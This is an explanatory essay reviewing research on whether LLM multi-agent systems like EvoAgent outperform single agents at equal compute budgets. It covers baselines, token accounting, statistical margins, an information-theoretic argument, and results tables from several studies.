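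These comparisons show that the whole EvoAgent procedure beat a single pass on all three tasks with this model, and that it used its time more effectively than Self-Refine. They don't show whether creating specialists was the reason, or whether EvoAgent would beat a vote over 14 answers.

#### Baselines for travel plans

For open-ended work like the Myrtle Beach plan, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests two substitutes for a vote. One is a program that compares the sampled plans and picks the one most similar to all the rest. This is a true single-agent baseline because no model call reads another agent's plan, but a program that measures similarity of wording may not pick a good itinerary.

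The other substitute is a single model call that reads all the independent plans and combines them. By the definition used here, this is a multi-agent system, but it has no specialists or repeated rounds. It may be the more useful test for EvoAgent, because it could join one plan's flight to another plan's room, as EvoAgent did. If it did so equally well with the same number of tokens, there would be little reason to create experts.

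Another check needs no new model calls. After three rounds, EvoAgent has its first answer and three helpers' answers. On the logic puzzles, a program could take a vote among these four answers and compare the result with EvoAgent's final answer. The vote isn't fully independent, because the helpers' descriptions depend on earlier answers, but it would show whether the merging calls are worth making.

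### Other ways a comparison goes wrong

#### Budgets that exist only on paper

A model asked to think for up to 10,000 tokens may use far fewer, so giving a single agent and a multi-agent system the same budget doesn't ensure that they do the same amount of reasoning. Tran and Kiela found that the visible reasoning from a single call to Google's Gemini 2.5 models levelled off well below the requested budget. Multi-agent systems with the same requested budget produced more visible reasoning because they spread it over several calls, which gave them an advantage in the comparison.

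Tran and Kiela tried to get the single agent to use more of its budget by telling it to list ambiguities in the question, propose interpretations and choose one before answering. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a budget of 500 tokens, accuracy rose from 39.1% to 42.3% on one set of questions but fell from 60.0% to 45.0% on another. A longer prompt evidently doesn't reliably make a model use its budget. Recording how many tokens each system used is safer, although the visible reasoning may not be all the reasoning that took place.

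Counting only thinking tokens has a different weakness, because it leaves out prompts. If a system's agents reread a long conversation in every round, this measure doesn't count the rereading. Total tokens do include it, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns that a server's own counts can omit prompt text it has stored from an earlier call.

Limits on answer length can also make the comparison unfair. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, 15.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's single-pass answers reached the limit, compared with 2.8% of the calls in a debate. The scoring program counted an answer as wrong if it couldn't find a choice in it, which happened with 16.0% of the single-pass answers. Part of any gain over that single pass would therefore come from having fewer answers cut off.

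#### Search costs

Some systems find their team design by trying many candidates on practice questions, but their reported cost covers only running the winning design. The full cost also includes testing the rejected candidates. This extra cost matters less the more the design is reused. Spread over a million later requests, it adds almost nothing to each, but if the design is used on only one test set, the search may cost more than the test itself.

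Searching among many team designs can also select one that scored well by chance. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a choice among 20 designs, none of them truly better than the baseline. The chosen design appeared to beat the baseline in 24.6% of the simulations when judged on the questions used to choose it, but in only 2.0% when judged on new questions. The search also raised total computation to 5.8 times what answering the test questions alone required.

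EvoAgent does no such search, since its creation prompts are the same for every request. A single agent should still get as much prompt tuning as the system it is compared with. The one in EvoAgent's comparison probably didn't, because the prompt for direct answering is just the question and the word "Answer".

#### Unequal tools and prompts

Yuan and colleagues tested one form of prompt tuning, called PromptRefine, in which the base model rewrites its own instructions three times without creating any helper. On average across GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro, this raised the share of commonsense constraints met from 59.5% to 63.0%, while EvoAgent reached 68.9%. Better instructions for a single agent therefore achieved more than a third of EvoAgent's gain on this measure. On the hard constraints, the base model scored 13.7%, PromptRefine 13.8% and EvoAgent 14.0%, so neither method helped much.

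Tools can produce much larger gaps. On SMFR, a benchmark with 588 items, Jwalapuram and colleagues report 96.5% for a human-designed multi-agent system and 57.0% for a single agent using self-consistency. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes that the multi-agent system had specialised tools and checkers that the single agent lacked, and these appear to account for the gain. Testing whether the other agents add anything would require a single agent with the same tools and checkers.

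Comparisons can also unfairly favour the single agent. In results from Zhang and colleagues (2025), AgentVerse on Llama-3.1-8B scored 5% to 25% on six benchmarks, while the same model with chain-of-thought scored 40% to 86%. A gap that large suggests the small model couldn't follow AgentVerse's procedure or produce the required format, so the gap is poor evidence about discussion among agents. Jwalapuram and colleagues gave their baselines a different advantage by reporting the best score across several runs. If six runs differ only by chance, the best score is expected to exceed the average by about 1.3 standard deviations.

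#### Small test sets

Two systems that are equally good will rarely get exactly the same score. If p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies on the same n questions, the standard error of the difference is

√[(v₁ + v₂ − 2φ√(v₁v₂)) / n], where v = p(1 − p)

The correlation φ measures how far the two systems succeed on the same questions. When both accuracies are near 50% and φ is 0.5, the 95% margin of error comes to roughly 1/√n:

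| Questions | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|
| 20 | 22 |
| 50 | 14 |
| 200 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 3 |

On the 200 logic puzzles, EvoAgent's 17-point lead over direct answering is well outside the margin of error, but its 5.5-point lead over AutoAgents is within it. The word-association game has only 50 items, so a six-point lead there is weak evidence, though the formula for that margin is only a rough guide because the game's score gives partial credit. Kim and colleagues (2026) used only 20 items per comparison on some coding tasks.

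Setting the temperature to 0 makes reruns on the same puzzles give much the same result, but a different 200 puzzles could still give a different one.

### When only the best score matters

Someone who needs one very good plan may not care whether it costs two cents or twenty. On this view, equal budgets don't matter, and the system to use is the one with the highest score.

A single pass is an unfair baseline even for users who reasonably care only about accuracy and not cost, because a user with unlimited money can also buy unlimited samples from a single agent. The comparison should be with the best a single agent can do at any price, which can be found by extending its cost curve until it flattens. The curve usually does flatten, because adding votes only makes the result more likely to be the model's most common answer. On a question with two possible answers, voting helps if the model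 is right more than half the time and hurts if it is right less often than that.

A system with helpers could in principle score above that ceiling. That would be stronger evidence than a win at equal budgets, because more votes would not close the gap. Yuan and colleagues have no such curve for EvoAgent, so it is unclear whether its scores are above what repeated sampling can reach or whether a dozen samples would match them for less money. The difference matters even to a buyer who doesn't mind the price.

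Other users care most about speed. Helpers that work in parallel might deliver an answer sooner than one agent thinking for a long time, but independent samples can also run in parallel. None of the nine studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined controlled for time, so they don't show whether helpers are faster.

### A checklist

For a system that creates helpers, PACE's rules and the problems above come down to the following steps.

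1. Before running the test, write down which resource the two sides will match.
2. Run a single pass and a vote over independent samples, with the temperature above 0. If answers can't be counted as votes, pick the most typical sample or have one call merge them without any roles.
3. Give the vote at least as many tokens as the system used. For EvoAgent with one helper and three rounds, start with about 15 samples and adjust the number from the logs.
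4. Record all six resources and the number of calls for both sides. Include the calls that create, screen and merge helpers, and the ones that fail.
5. Check how many tokens each side really used, and how many answers hit a length limit or couldn't be scored.
6. Give the single agent the same models, documents, tools and checkers, and as much work on its prompt.
7. Choose the number of helpers, the number of rounds and the baseline's settings on questions that aren't in the final test. Report what the search cost.
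8. Report the number of test questions and a margin of error for the difference. A simple way to get one is to redraw the questions at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the difference between the two systems each time.
9. If a baseline that used no more did as well, report no coordination effect. If the system beat a baseline that used at least as much, report a gain over that baseline and name it. Otherwise, call the result undetermined.

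## When another agent can add something

A matched comparison measures whether helpers added something on one set of tasks. Tran and Kiela argue more generally that if a single agent already has all the information, messages from other agents cannot give it new information about the answer. This argument is sound but applies to fewer cases than it seems to.

### The data processing argument

*Mutual information* measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A question with four equally likely answers has two bits of uncertainty, because two yes-or-no questions would settle it. A clue that rules out two of the answers leaves one bit of uncertainty, so it shares one bit of mutual information with the answer, while an irrelevant clue shares none.

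Tran and Kiela write Y for the correct answer, C for everything in the single agent's context, including its earlier reasoning, and M for the messages that agents pass to one another. The argument then has four steps:

1. The agents produce M from C. They may summarise, select or add randomness, but they have no other source.
2. M is therefore connected to the answer only through C. Anyone who already knows C learns nothing more about Y from M.
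3. By the *data processing inequality*, a standard theorem of information theory, processing C cannot add information about Y, so I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).
4. The lowest error rate that anyone could reach from C is no higher than the lowest anyone could reach from M.

The last step holds because a single agent with C could write the same messages M to itself and apply whatever rule the multi-agent system uses on them. It would then make the same errors, so its best method is at least as good as the multi-agent system's.

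Tran and Kiela's version of the theorem compares an agent that reads everything with one that reads only messages. EvoAgent's merging call reads the request as well as the helper's answer, so a version by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi fits it better. In that version, if the agents' private evidence adds nothing to the evidence they share, adding the whole transcript to the shared evidence leaves the best possible accuracy exactly the same. The theorem therefore gives a tie for a system like EvoAgent, whereas Tran and Kiela's version allows for a loss.

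*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies the same inequality to repeated rounds. If each round works only from the previous round's output, information about the evidence cannot increase, and voting or summarising between rounds can lose some of it. It can increase only when a round also receives input directly from the evidence. EvoAgent puts the request into every prompt, so this gradual loss shouldn't affect it.

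### Why the theorem doesn't settle the question

The "best accuracy" in these results is what an ideal reader with unlimited computation would achieve. Such a reader would solve every logic puzzle, because the clues determine the answer. Llama-3.1-70B solved half of them when answering directly. It had all the information it needed to solve the rest but failed to deduce the answers.

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, separate these two sources of error by writing a planner's risk of a wrong decision as V + e, where V is the lowest risk possible with the information it has and e is the extra risk from using that information badly. More computation can reduce only e, so reducing V requires a new source of information.

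In one example, a service centre has capacity for eleven of twelve appointments and needs an outside provider for the last one. A critic can spot an overbooked schedule without opening another record, but it can't name an available provider unless some agent has read which ones are available.

For direct answering on the logic puzzles, V is zero and e is 50%. EvoAgent cut e to 33%, which is compatible with the theorem. The inequality does not rule out gains from processing the same information again, and such gains do not require a second agent. For example, a vote over 40 samples uses only the original question, yet it raised PaLM's accuracy on grade-school maths by almost 18 points.

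Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore points out that the theorem does not imply that either debate or voting is better at equal tokens. Both apply computation to the same information, and only experiments can establish which uses it better. Tran and Kiela's proof contains no token count, although they present their argument as one about fixed token budgets. Their experiments do match thinking tokens, so they are better evidence for the single agent than the proof is.

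### When the context gets long

Tran and Kiela explicitly assume that the single agent makes perfect use of its context, then extend the argument to an agent that effectively reads a degraded version of C, with parts missing, garbled or buried among distractions. More damage raises the agent's lowest possible error rate. The other agents' messages still come from the undamaged C. The inequality guarantees that C is at least as informative as those messages, but not that the degraded version is, so a multi-agent system could perform better.

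The extension assumes that the other agents have better access to C than the single agent does. This is plausible if each of them reads only part of the material. It is much less plausible for EvoAgent, because its helpers are the same model reading the same long request, and its merging call reads that request plus two complete answers.

There is good evidence that models perform worse on longer inputs. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, cite a test in which eleven of thirteen models fell below half their short-context score once the input reached 32,000 tokens. The models were from the GPT-4o generation, and newer ones may do better.

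Anchan and Sen also model how the damage grows over a task. In their model, each step's chance of failing rises with the amount of text in the context. Giving the next step to a fresh agent shortens the context, but each handover loses information because the new agent gets only a summary.

They illustrate this with a ledger in which every transaction adds 400 tokens. A single agent's chance of failing a step is about 1% at the start, 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th. With a fresh agent for each transaction, the chance would stay near 1%, plus about 2% for each handover. Over the whole ledger, the single agent is more likely to finish without an error if there are up to 21 transactions, and the chain of fresh agents is more likely to do so if there are more. At 100 transactions, the single agent almost never succeeds and the chain succeeds only about 5% of the time, so the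 chain may still not be useful even where it does better.

Anchan and Sen chose those numbers to be plausible, but a chain also beat the single agent when they ran a real ledger task with 20 or more steps. If extra text did no harm, handovers would have only drawbacks and the single agent would do better at every length. The sub-agents in AOrchestra and in Anthropic's research system start with short contexts, so they could benefit in this way.

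### What EvoAgent's helpers have to work with

Yuan and colleagues give EvoAgent's helpers the same request and information as the base model, so the helpers bring no new evidence. Each helper's description adds none either, because the base model wrote it from the request and its own current answer.

A model's weights also store facts, but the helpers share those facts. When the description of the political historian mentioned Margaret Thatcher, it brought out something already stored in the weights. Bringing out a stored fact can be valuable, because a model often fails to use what it has stored. It lowers e and leaves V unchanged, so the natural comparison is with a single agent that uses the same number of tokens on the same request.

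To bring in something new, a helper would need a source that the base model lacks, such as a search tool or the knowledge stored in a different model.

### When exchanging answers starts to hurt

Agents can change one another's conclusions without new evidence, for better or worse. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives the point at which the harm outweighs the benefit.

Let p be the share of agents with the right answer before a round of discussion. Let *a* be the probability that a wrong agent switches to the right answer, and *b* the probability that a right agent switches to a wrong one. After the round, the share of right agents is

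p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

The change is therefore

p′ − p = (1 − p)a − pb

The first term counts the agents that discussion corrects and the second those that it misleads. They are equal when

p* = a / (a + b)

Below p*, discussion raises accuracy. Above it, discussion lowers accuracy, because few agents are left to correct and many could be misled.

Suppose a wrong agent has a 0.3 chance of being corrected and a right agent a 0.1 chance of being misled. The threshold is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, so discussion helps only if fewer than 75% of the agents start out right. If 60 of 100 agents start out right, discussion corrects 12 of the 40 wrong ones and misleads 6 of the 60 right ones, so 66 are right afterwards. If 90 start out right, it corrects 3 and misleads 9, which leaves 84 right. Discussion makes the second group less accurate even though a wrong agent is three times as likely to switch as a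 right one.

More rounds bring both groups closer to 75. Each round multiplies the distance from 75 by 1 − a − b, which is 0.6 here. The first group goes from 66 to about 70 and then 72, and the second from 84 to about 80 and then 78.

The same arithmetic works for EvoAgent if *a* is the chance that a merge repairs a wrong answer and *b* the chance that it spoils a right one. If EvoAgent's first answers to the 200 logic puzzles were as accurate as direct answering, its merges repaired 34 more answers than they spoiled. The number spoiled cannot be calculated from the published scores. With a stronger base model, there would be fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to spoil, so the gain should be smaller unless *a* and *b* also change.

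#### What the threshold leaves out

The derivation treats *a* and *b* as constants, but a real agent is probably more likely to switch when most of the others disagree with it. The threshold is also hard to test, because if researchers estimate *a* and *b* from a transcript, the estimated threshold will be above the starting accuracy exactly when accuracy rose, so the estimate adds nothing to the observed result. Some agents would also switch if they just answered again, so a proper control has the agents answer a second time without reading anyone else's answer.

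Raising the average agent's accuracy is also not enough to beat a vote. If five agents each have an independent 60% chance of being right on a question with two options, a majority vote among them is right 68% of the time. The discussion in the example above raises each agent's accuracy only to 66%, and voting after it adds little if the agents now mostly give the same answers.

The clearest example is a group of agents that just copy one another at random until they all agree. Each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but the vote's accuracy falls by eight points, to 60%.

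### Three routes to a gain

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists three conditions under which communication can raise accuracy, but doesn't claim the list is complete. Each condition needs its own control, and apparently none of the published comparisons pooled in the PACE study included any of these controls.

#### Evidence split between agents

In the first case, agents hold different evidence, and their combined evidence contains information about the answer that their shared context lacks. The first premise of Tran and Kiela's argument then fails, because the messages no longer come from what the single agent already has.

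An example with three bits shows why the evidence has to be considered jointly. Three agents each see a different fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 otherwise. All three flips together determine the answer, but one or two give no information about it because the unseen flips are equally likely to make the total odd or even. A test of whether one agent's evidence helped a single other agent would therefore find no benefit, although pooling all the evidence raises accuracy from 50% to 100%. Voting wouldn't help either, because every agent would be guessing.

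*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) uses a more practical task. One agent knows an error code, and another has a manual that gives a yes-or-no service decision for each of 16 or 64 codes. Neither agent alone can do better than guessing. If the first agent sends the code, which takes 4 or 6 bits, the second can look up the decision. If the second agent had to send its message without knowing the code, it would need to include nearly the whole manual. The amount of communication needed therefore depends on which agent sends the message.

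When evidence is split between agents, a program can sometimes combine their reports without a further model call, so no agent has to read another's message. In another of the paper's tasks, three agents each have a sensor reading that is right 70% of the time, and they share an inspection result. If the sensors' errors are independent, a program that takes a majority vote of the readings alone would be right 78% of the time.

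Sharing evidence works only if the agents mention the relevant facts and the reader combines them correctly. By the data processing inequality, one ideal agent with all the evidence would do at least as well as any such team, so splitting the evidence needs a reason, such as privacy or a context that would otherwise grow too long. The controls are a vote among agents with the same partial views, a run in which every agent sees everything, and a single agent with all the evidence.

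#### An outside check

The second route is a checker that accepts correct changes more readily than wrong ones. A unit test for code is one example, and a program that adds up the prices in a travel plan is another. If the checker accepts a share *r* of correct changes and a share *w* of wrong ones, *a* becomes *ar* and *b* becomes *bw*. Discussion then raises accuracy when

w < (a/b) × ((1 − p)/p) × r

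For the group that started at 90%, this works out to w < r/3, so a checker that accepts 90% of correct changes must accept fewer than 30% of wrong ones. If it accepts 10% of wrong changes, accuracy rises from 90% to 91.8%, whereas without the checker it falls to 84%. The checker has to be stricter when the agents are already more accurate.

EvoAgent instead relies on the base model's judgement, and a model that made a mistake may well approve the same mistake from a copy of itself.

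A single agent could use the checker too, by writing many programs and keeping one that passes the tests. The right control is therefore a single agent that samples programs independently, with the same checker and the same number of tokens.

#### Errors that differ between models

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. By the formula for effective team size, five agents whose answers have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent agents. If using different models lowered the correlation to 0.25, five agents would be equivalent to 2.5 independent ones. Two models with different names can still share most of their errors, so researchers have to measure the overlap.

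Mixing different models can raise accuracy without any coordination, because less correlated errors help a vote as well as a discussion, and a vote involves no communication. The discussion deserves credit only if it beats both a vote among the same models and the best of those models using self-consistency at equal cost. EvoAgent uses one model throughout, so it can't gain accuracy this way. EvoMAS could choose among three models when it beat EvoAgent by 10.5 points, and a vote among those three would be the obvious baseline for that result.

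## What comparisons at matched budgets have found

When researchers give a single agent several attempts, or the same budget as a system with helpers, the single agent usually does as well or better. Exceptions include some results for EvoAgent.

### Six generated systems against a vote

In June 2026, Jwalapuram and colleagues published the most direct test of automatically generated systems. EvoAgent was not among the six they chose:

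- DyLAN starts with a general assistant and three specialists, lets them interact for up to three rounds, and keeps the ones that a model ranks highest.
- MAS-Zero has a model design a team for each question and revise it several times, starting from standard methods such as voting and debate. A verifier picks the answer from all the attempts.
- ADAS has a model write new multi-agent programs, test them on practice questions and build on the results.
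- AFlow also searches through programs, using a tree search to decide which one to improve next.
- MaAS trains a controller that picks a sequence of steps for each question and can stop early.
- MAS-Orchestra trains an orchestrator by reinforcement learning to hand questions to four kinds of sub-agent, such as a debate or a self-critic.

DyLAN is the closest to EvoAgent because a model wrote its specialists' descriptions. But the model wrote one set per benchmark (a physicist, a chemist and a biologist for all the science questions), while EvoAgent writes a new set for every request.

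The baseline was a majority vote over five chains of thought. The table shows the results with GPT-5. GPQA-Diamond is the hardest part of GPQA, and HLE-Maths is the maths part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test for AI models. SWE-bench Lite consists of real software issues, and BrowseComp-Plus requires finding facts in a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Each cell lists percent accuracy, then the cost of the whole test, including any search for a good design.

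| Method | GPQA-Diamond | HLE-Maths | SWE-bench Lite | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 87.1 / $7 | 29.9 / $34 | 43.9 / $15 | 83.3 / $13 |
| Vote of five | 87.4 / $46 | 33.9 / $116 | 57.1 / $286 | 83.9 / $67 |
| DyLAN | 82.3 / $38 | 35.5 / $115 | 56.0 / $227 | 76.2 / $46 |
| MAS-Zero | 86.8 / $637 | 38.2 / $1,288 | 45.5 / $998 | 71.6 / $1,370 |
| ADAS | 85.2 / $832 | 34.6 / $847 | 27.2 / $125 | 67.6 / $650 |
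| AFlow | 84.1 / $275 | 32.7 / $785 | 39.1 / $998 | 75.8 / $190 |
| MaAS | 87.0 / $39 | 35.3 / $221 | 32.7 / $95 | 81.6 / $126 |
| MAS-Orchestra | 85.5 / $42 | 37.6 / $147 | 41.8 / $84 | 77.9 / $87 |

On two of the four benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and BrowseComp-Plus, a single chain of thought with no vote scored higher than all six systems and cost less than any of them, although MaAS came within 0.2 points on GPQA-Diamond.

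On HLE-Maths, by contrast, five of the six systems beat the vote, by 0.7 to 4.3 points. MAS-Zero did best but cost eleven times as much as the vote. MAS-Orchestra gained almost as much and cost 27% more than the vote. A larger vote might have matched either system.

The generated systems did better in some comparisons with other models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE-Maths, MaAS scored 34.5% for $249, while the vote scored 26.2% for $244. On GPQA-Diamond, DyLAN beat the vote by about four points with both Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and it cost less each time. Four points is only seven questions out of 166, which is within the margin of error. The MaAS lead is a little outside the margin, but it comes from a single run, and a few differences this large could easily be luck among the study's hundred or so such comparisons.

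Sajjadi Mohammadabadi later applied the directional rule to 107 multi-agent results from this study. In 75, a baseline that cost no more did at least as well. In seven, the multi-agent system beat a baseline that cost at least as much. The other 25 were undetermined.

The comparison is a little unfair to the generated systems. Jwalapuram and colleagues used the best baseline score from several runs. To save money, they also shortened ADAS's search with GPT-5, from 30 rounds to as few as five on SWE-bench Lite. The costs include the search, which was spread over only 166 to 268 questions per test.

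The SWE-bench baseline is also hard to interpret. Two code patches almost never match exactly, so it is unclear what a majority vote would count. The vote cost 19 times as much as one chain of thought, so it probably involved more than drawing five samples and counting matches.

### A task that suits several agents

The four benchmarks might be a poor fit for teams, so Jwalapuram and colleagues built a finance task that should suit them. Each of the 588 questions lists a month of share prices for several companies and the trades of two to six investors. In one example, George, Kevin and Michael have all sold Nvidia shares that they have not yet bought. The question is who could buy the shares earliest and make a 1% profit overall. George can pay up to $189.67 a share and Michael up to $181.82, while no date works for Kevin. Shares were available at George's price before Michael's, so the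 answer is George.

The work can be divided by investor, and the researchers designed their own system to use this division. One agent turns the question into a structured list. For each investor, an extractor agent then finds the relevant prices and a calculator agent works out the price needed. An ordinary Python program runs these agents in parallel and compares the dates.

| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5 |
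|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of five | 22.1 / $170 | 26.1 / $15 | 57.0 / $478 |
| DyLAN | 18.9 / $514 | 32.7 / $73 | 61.3 / $1,190 |
| AFlow | 19.8 / $293 | 20.3 / $18 | 56.9 / $901 |
| MAS-Zero | 13.2 / $5,250 | 15.8 / $128 | 33.8 / $9,239 |
| Expert-designed system | 22.6 / $245 | 36.1 / $5 | 96.5 / $555 |

Generated systems significantly beat the vote in only three cases: DyLAN with GPT-OSS-120B, DyLAN with GPT-5, and MAS-Orchestra with GPT-5, which gained six points. All three cost about two to five times as much as the vote. The expert-designed system did far better with GPT-5, and with GPT-OSS-120B it beat the vote by ten points at about a third of the cost.

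So a multi-agent system can be worth building, and the automatic methods failed to find this one. The gain may not have come from the agents' communication, because the single agent had no program to divide up the work and compare the dates. Long context is an unlikely explanation. The paper describes price tables of more than 50,000 tokens, but the average prompt in its statistics is about 4,300 tokens, which is short for these models.

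### Equal thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela instead gave one agent and five multi-agent designs the same limit on thinking tokens, which they varied from 100 to 10,000 per question. They tested four models on FRAMES and the four-step questions from MuSiQue, both of which require combining facts. The prompts contained only the question, so the models answered from memory.

In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into steps and each worker passes its result to the next. In the subtask design, workers solve separate parts at the same time. The roles design sends the whole question to two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic. This makes it the closest design to EvoAgent, although people wrote its roles in advance. In the debate design, two agents answer and then criticise each other. In the ensemble design, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer. The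 table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the models and question sets.

| Token limit | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
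| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent led at token limits of 500 and above. Its lead over the best multi-agent design was largest, at three points, with a limit of 1,000, and had almost disappeared by 10,000. But the limits are only caps, and the multi-agent designs mostly caught up by using tokens that the single agent left unused. With the open-weight model Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue and a limit of 10,000, the single agent used an average of 1,462 tokens, while the roles design used 5,785 and still scored about three points lower.

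The single agent also produced only one chain of thought. Tran and Kiela did not test a majority vote, which could have used the leftover tokens, so the best single-agent result may be higher than the table shows.

#### The exception at 100 tokens

With a limit of 100 thinking tokens, every multi-agent design except the ensemble beat the single agent. Much of this advantage comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which doesn't strictly keep to the limit. On FRAMES, its single agent used a reported 84 thinking tokens and scored 36.8%, while the sequential design used a reported 281, nearly three times the limit, and scored 65.4%.

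With Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-R1-70B, which kept to the limit, the sequential design led by only about two points on average. Even that lead may not come from coordination, because the workers' written results don't count as thinking tokens and may have given the system some extra reasoning outside the limit.

#### Where each approach went wrong

Tran and Kiela also compared individual answers to 1,175 MuSiQue questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, 124 questions were answered correctly only by the single agent and 72 only by the sequential design. The sequential design considered about twice as many people, places and other named things. This sometimes led it to an answer the single agent never considered, but it also drifted from the question more often. In 23 of the 124 cases where only the single agent was right, the right answer appeared in the sequential design's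 reasoning but not in its final answer.

#### Damaged reasoning

Under the information argument, a multi-agent system can do better than a single agent that makes poor use of its context. Tran and Kiela tested this with Qwen3-30B by deleting words from its input text, masking them, replacing them with random ones, or adding irrelevant sentences.

On undamaged text, the single agent scored 26.0% and the sequential design 22.9%. When random words replaced 70% of the text, the sequential design led by 22.5% to 20.0%. When 70% of the text was masked instead, it led by about one point, which is within the noise. The single agent still scored higher when the text contained irrelevant sentences and when deletion was heaviest.

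This experiment is weak evidence about long documents, because the researchers damaged only the reasoning the model had already written and left the question intact. The sequential design scored between 21.5% and 23.3% whatever the damage, so it probably relied less on that reasoning than on the results its workers passed along, which the researchers did not damage. The experiment therefore shows that written intermediate results, which a single agent could also produce, can protect against damaged reasoning.

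### Nine studies together

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined the published tables of nine studies, including the two above, covering 516 multi-agent configurations. In 474 comparisons with a sampled or budget-matched baseline, the multi-agent system scored 4.2 points lower on average, and it tied or trailed the baseline in 74% of them.

Five of the studies compared the same multi-agent systems with both a single pass and a vote, in 318 cases. The multi-agent system beat the single pass in 123 of these cases, but in 53 of the 123 it failed to beat the vote. Only 15 of those 53 wins over the single pass were clearly larger than chance would produce.

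Under the directional rule, 356 configurations did not beat a baseline that used the same budget or less, 51 beat a baseline that used the same budget or more, and 109 were undetermined. Of the 51 wins, 32 come from Tran and Kiela's sequential and debate designs. Their published scores imply that 16 of these were at the 100-token limit and that 15 of the other 16 used Gemini models, whose budgets are hard to enforce. Most of the apparent wins at a matched budget are therefore doubtful.

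The average is also less certain than it looks:

- Six of the nine studies set out to question multi-agent systems, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the first five without a systematic search.
- One study supplies 180 of the 516 configurations. Leaving it out reduces the average deficit from 4.2 points to 2.9.
- Results vary a lot between studies. If a baseline scored 60% in a new study, the statistical model would allow the multi-agent system anything from about 47% to 63%.
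- Four of the studies are mainly about debate, so they say little about specialists that a model writes for the task.

Papers that introduce new systems probably err in the other direction, by overstating the gains. One method in the collection scored 8.9 points above the baselines in the paper that introduced it, but 2.4 points below the baseline in a later audit.

### A debate and a vote with the same tokens

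Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new experiment, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B. Five copies of the model debated 250 MMLU-Pro questions for three rounds and answered 56.7% correctly. Voting scored an estimated 58.1% with the same number of tokens. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points lower for debate to 3.5 points higher, so a small benefit from debate is still possible. In a *mixture of agents*, several agents answer independently and another model call combines their answers. This design did clearly worse than voting, scoring 7.2 points lower.

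Debate also produced false confidence. After debating, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

The experiment included a placebo debate to test whether the content of the messages mattered. Each message in it came from a debate about a different question. The placebo scored 55.0%, less than two points below the real debate, so most of what the debate achieved didn't depend on what the agents told one another about the question.

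#### Split evidence

In the second task, communication was more likely to help. Five agents had to choose the best of four candidates. All of them saw the same four criteria, which favoured a wrong candidate. Six further criteria together favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of these. No agent could reliably find the answer alone, but the group had all the information needed to find it.

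| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5 | 777 |
| Placebo debate | 24.8 | 34,819 |
| Debate | 18.2 | 23,604 |
| Vote of five | 7.7 | 3,965 |
| Vote of 30 | 1.0 | 23,002 |

Debate beat the vote of 30 by 17 points at almost the same cost, on a task where random guessing would score 25%. The difference may not be a gain from coordination, because the shared criteria led every agent to favour the same wrong candidate, and more votes only made that candidate more certain to win.

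The debate failed largely because the agents didn't share what they knew. They mentioned all the private criteria in only 6% of the debates. An agent almost never abandoned the wrong candidate after seeing its four peers choose it, but often did after seeing unrelated messages. This is probably why the placebo did better than the real debate.

An 8-billion-parameter model may just be bad at this kind of discussion, but DeepSeek-R1-14B also did badly in a smaller test. It answered all 50 questions correctly when one agent had all the evidence and none when the agents had to pool it. The model did 94% of its writing in reasoning that the other agents couldn't see.

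Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested the other two possible sources of improvement. Mixing Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-7B made the agents' errors less alike but improved voting by only 0.3 points. On 80 programming tasks with split evidence and a code checker, debate scored 8.7 points above the placebo, although the interval just includes zero. This result is the most promising of the three but needs a larger test.

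### Systems that beat a stronger baseline

The best evidence for a generated system at a matched budget comes from *EvoMAS*. On SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one agent fixed 33.6% of the issues using 2.3 million tokens. Letting it keep working until it had used 29 million made no difference. Ten separate attempts, with a model choosing the best, used 40 million tokens and reached 37.8%. EvoMAS reached 42.7% with 29 million. Under the directional rule, this counts as a gain over the ten-attempt baseline, which used more tokens and scored lower.

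The gain may not come from coordination alone. By default, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the teams, and EvoMAS could learn from one issue to the next, which the ten separate attempts could not. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role removed the advantage of a stronger supervisor. EvoMAS still led, scoring 79.1% against 71.4% for a single agent that kept working, at 31 million tokens each. But letting a single agent keep working had brought no gain with the older model, so ten separate attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have been a better baseline.

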